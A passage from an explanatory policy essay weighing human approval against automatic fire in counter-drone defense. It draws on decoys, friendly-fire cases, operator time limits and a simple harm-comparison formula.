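A pulse can also damage friendly electronics. In Indiana, an audience member chose one of two drones flying close together, and Leonidas disabled it and spared the other. Sparing a friendly drone among sixty would be much harder, and someone would have to know it was there.

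In October 2026 the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers for a trial at American bases. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the program, said there was "no silver bullet," according to *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026).

### Fooling a machine and fooling a person

An attacker can try to make an automatic defense waste its ammunition. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that Ukraine already uses wooden decoys on the ground to draw expensive Russian weapons. Russia sends decoy drones to make defenders waste ammunition.

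How much a human check helps depends on how many interceptors the defense has. Suppose 24 of 60 tracks are decoys, and the defense has 48 interceptors that never miss. An automatic system that can't tell decoys from real drones fires all 48 at a random mix and lets about seven real drones through. A person who rejects 80 percent of the decoys, but also wrongly rejects 10 percent of the real drones, fires about 37 interceptors and lets about four real drones through. With 60 interceptors, the automatic system would stop every drone, while the person would still let about four through. In this example, checking helps only if the defense has fewer than about 54 interceptors and enough time to check. Better software could also sort decoys from real drones.

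The other danger is firing on friendly forces. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites friendly fire by the Patriot system in 2003 as evidence that even simple automation is dangerous when people lose control of it.

Advocates reply that people make such mistakes too. The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, when real soldiers in combat are biased, emotional and tired. He expects that machines will eventually follow the laws of war better than people do.

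Ramos (2026) opposes letting machines make lethal decisions, but in *We Shot the Wrong People* he describes a human error from his own service. After twenty hours of fighting in Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers and machine gunners both reported the enemy, and he authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded.

People also make mistakes when they are not exhausted or facing a mass raid. In February 2026, U.S. border officers in Texas fired a laser at what they thought was a drone but may have been a party balloon, according to Scoles. Two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to the border agency.

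People can also ignore a real attack. In January 2024 a single drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The radar had detected it, but the crew dismissed the track as too far away, too slow or "possibly birds or trash," according to the final investigation. An automatic system might have fired at the drone, but it might also have fired at many birds, since older radars in the region showed dozens of false tracks.

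Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that the case for human decisions never depended on humans being faultless. The laws of war were written for people, with human abilities and limits in mind. This argument is weaker when the target is an unmanned drone, but it applies fully to an airliner or friendly jet that air defenses might hit by mistake.

Machine errors are also easier to exploit repeatedly. A decoy that fools one copy of the software will probably fool every copy until someone fixes the flaw. Different crews make more varied mistakes, though a crew with a false belief can repeat its mistake, as USS Gettysburg's did.

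### When approving each target fails

A swarm overwhelms approval of each target when many drones arrive at once, there are few operators and they have very little time to decide. The exercise about Taiwan included an attack by thirty autonomous jet drones launched together. If two operators had 30 seconds to decide and needed 15 for each target, they could approve four shots. Even at 5 seconds each, barely enough time to click, they could approve only twelve. Either way, most of the drones would get through, even if the base had thirty interceptors ready.

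None of these conditions is enough on its own. Two operators can handle thirty drones that arrive over an hour, or two drones that leave only 15 seconds to respond.

The absence of friendly aircraft matters for a different reason. It doesn't make approval any slower, but it removes most of the mistakes that approval could prevent. Suppose u hostile drones would get through only because nobody had time to approve fire, and each would do harm h. There are also F friendly aircraft nearby, an automatic system would shoot down each with probability e, and losing one would do harm H. Automatic fire then does less harm if

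u × h > F × e × H

In the example with thirty drones and 15-second approvals, u is 26. With four friendly aircraft nearby and a 5 percent chance of hitting each, the system would shoot down 0.2 friendly aircraft on average. Automatic fire would be worse only if losing one aircraft were more than 130 times as bad as one drone hit, which could be true of a full airliner. With no friendly aircraft nearby, the right side is zero, and automatic fire is better if it stops even one more drone.

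The formula assumes that human approval would catch every mistake, which favors the skeptic. It leaves out the risk that stray shells or falling interceptors could hit people on the ground. That risk is lower for a gun firing over open water than for the same gun in a city.

Some supporters of human control accept such exceptions. Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress guarantee a person at least 5 seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but it would exclude time-critical defensive systems.

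The sleeping base that Emil Michael described to Pirate Wires could meet all four conditions if its own aircraft were on the ground and no civilian traffic was nearby. The Ukrainian power station in the earlier example doesn't meet them because it is next to an airport.

A crew can also approve each target until a raid becomes too large, then switch to automatic fire. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* says that sailors can already do this with the Phalanx gun, and that about 40 militaries have weapons with some autonomy of this kind. Knowing when to switch is difficult, but the Dutch naval experiment suggested that a count of unexamined tracks would be a better signal than the crew's sense of being overwhelmed.

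The crew would also have to be sure that no friendly aircraft were nearby, and an attacker can make that difficult. Militants in Iraq and Syria learned which corridors American aircraft used for landing and programmed their drones to fly through them. If a rule had banned automatic fire in those corridors, a human would still have had to approve firing on the drones there.

Commanders can clear the airspace in advance, but then they lose the help of their own fighters. The Coyote launcher at al-Tanf wouldn't work if it detected a friendly aircraft's transponder, so fighters had to stay more than 10 miles away, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In April 2024 fighters destroyed most of the drones that the coalition stopped. Keeping fighters away from every automatic launcher could prevent more interceptions than automatic fire would add.
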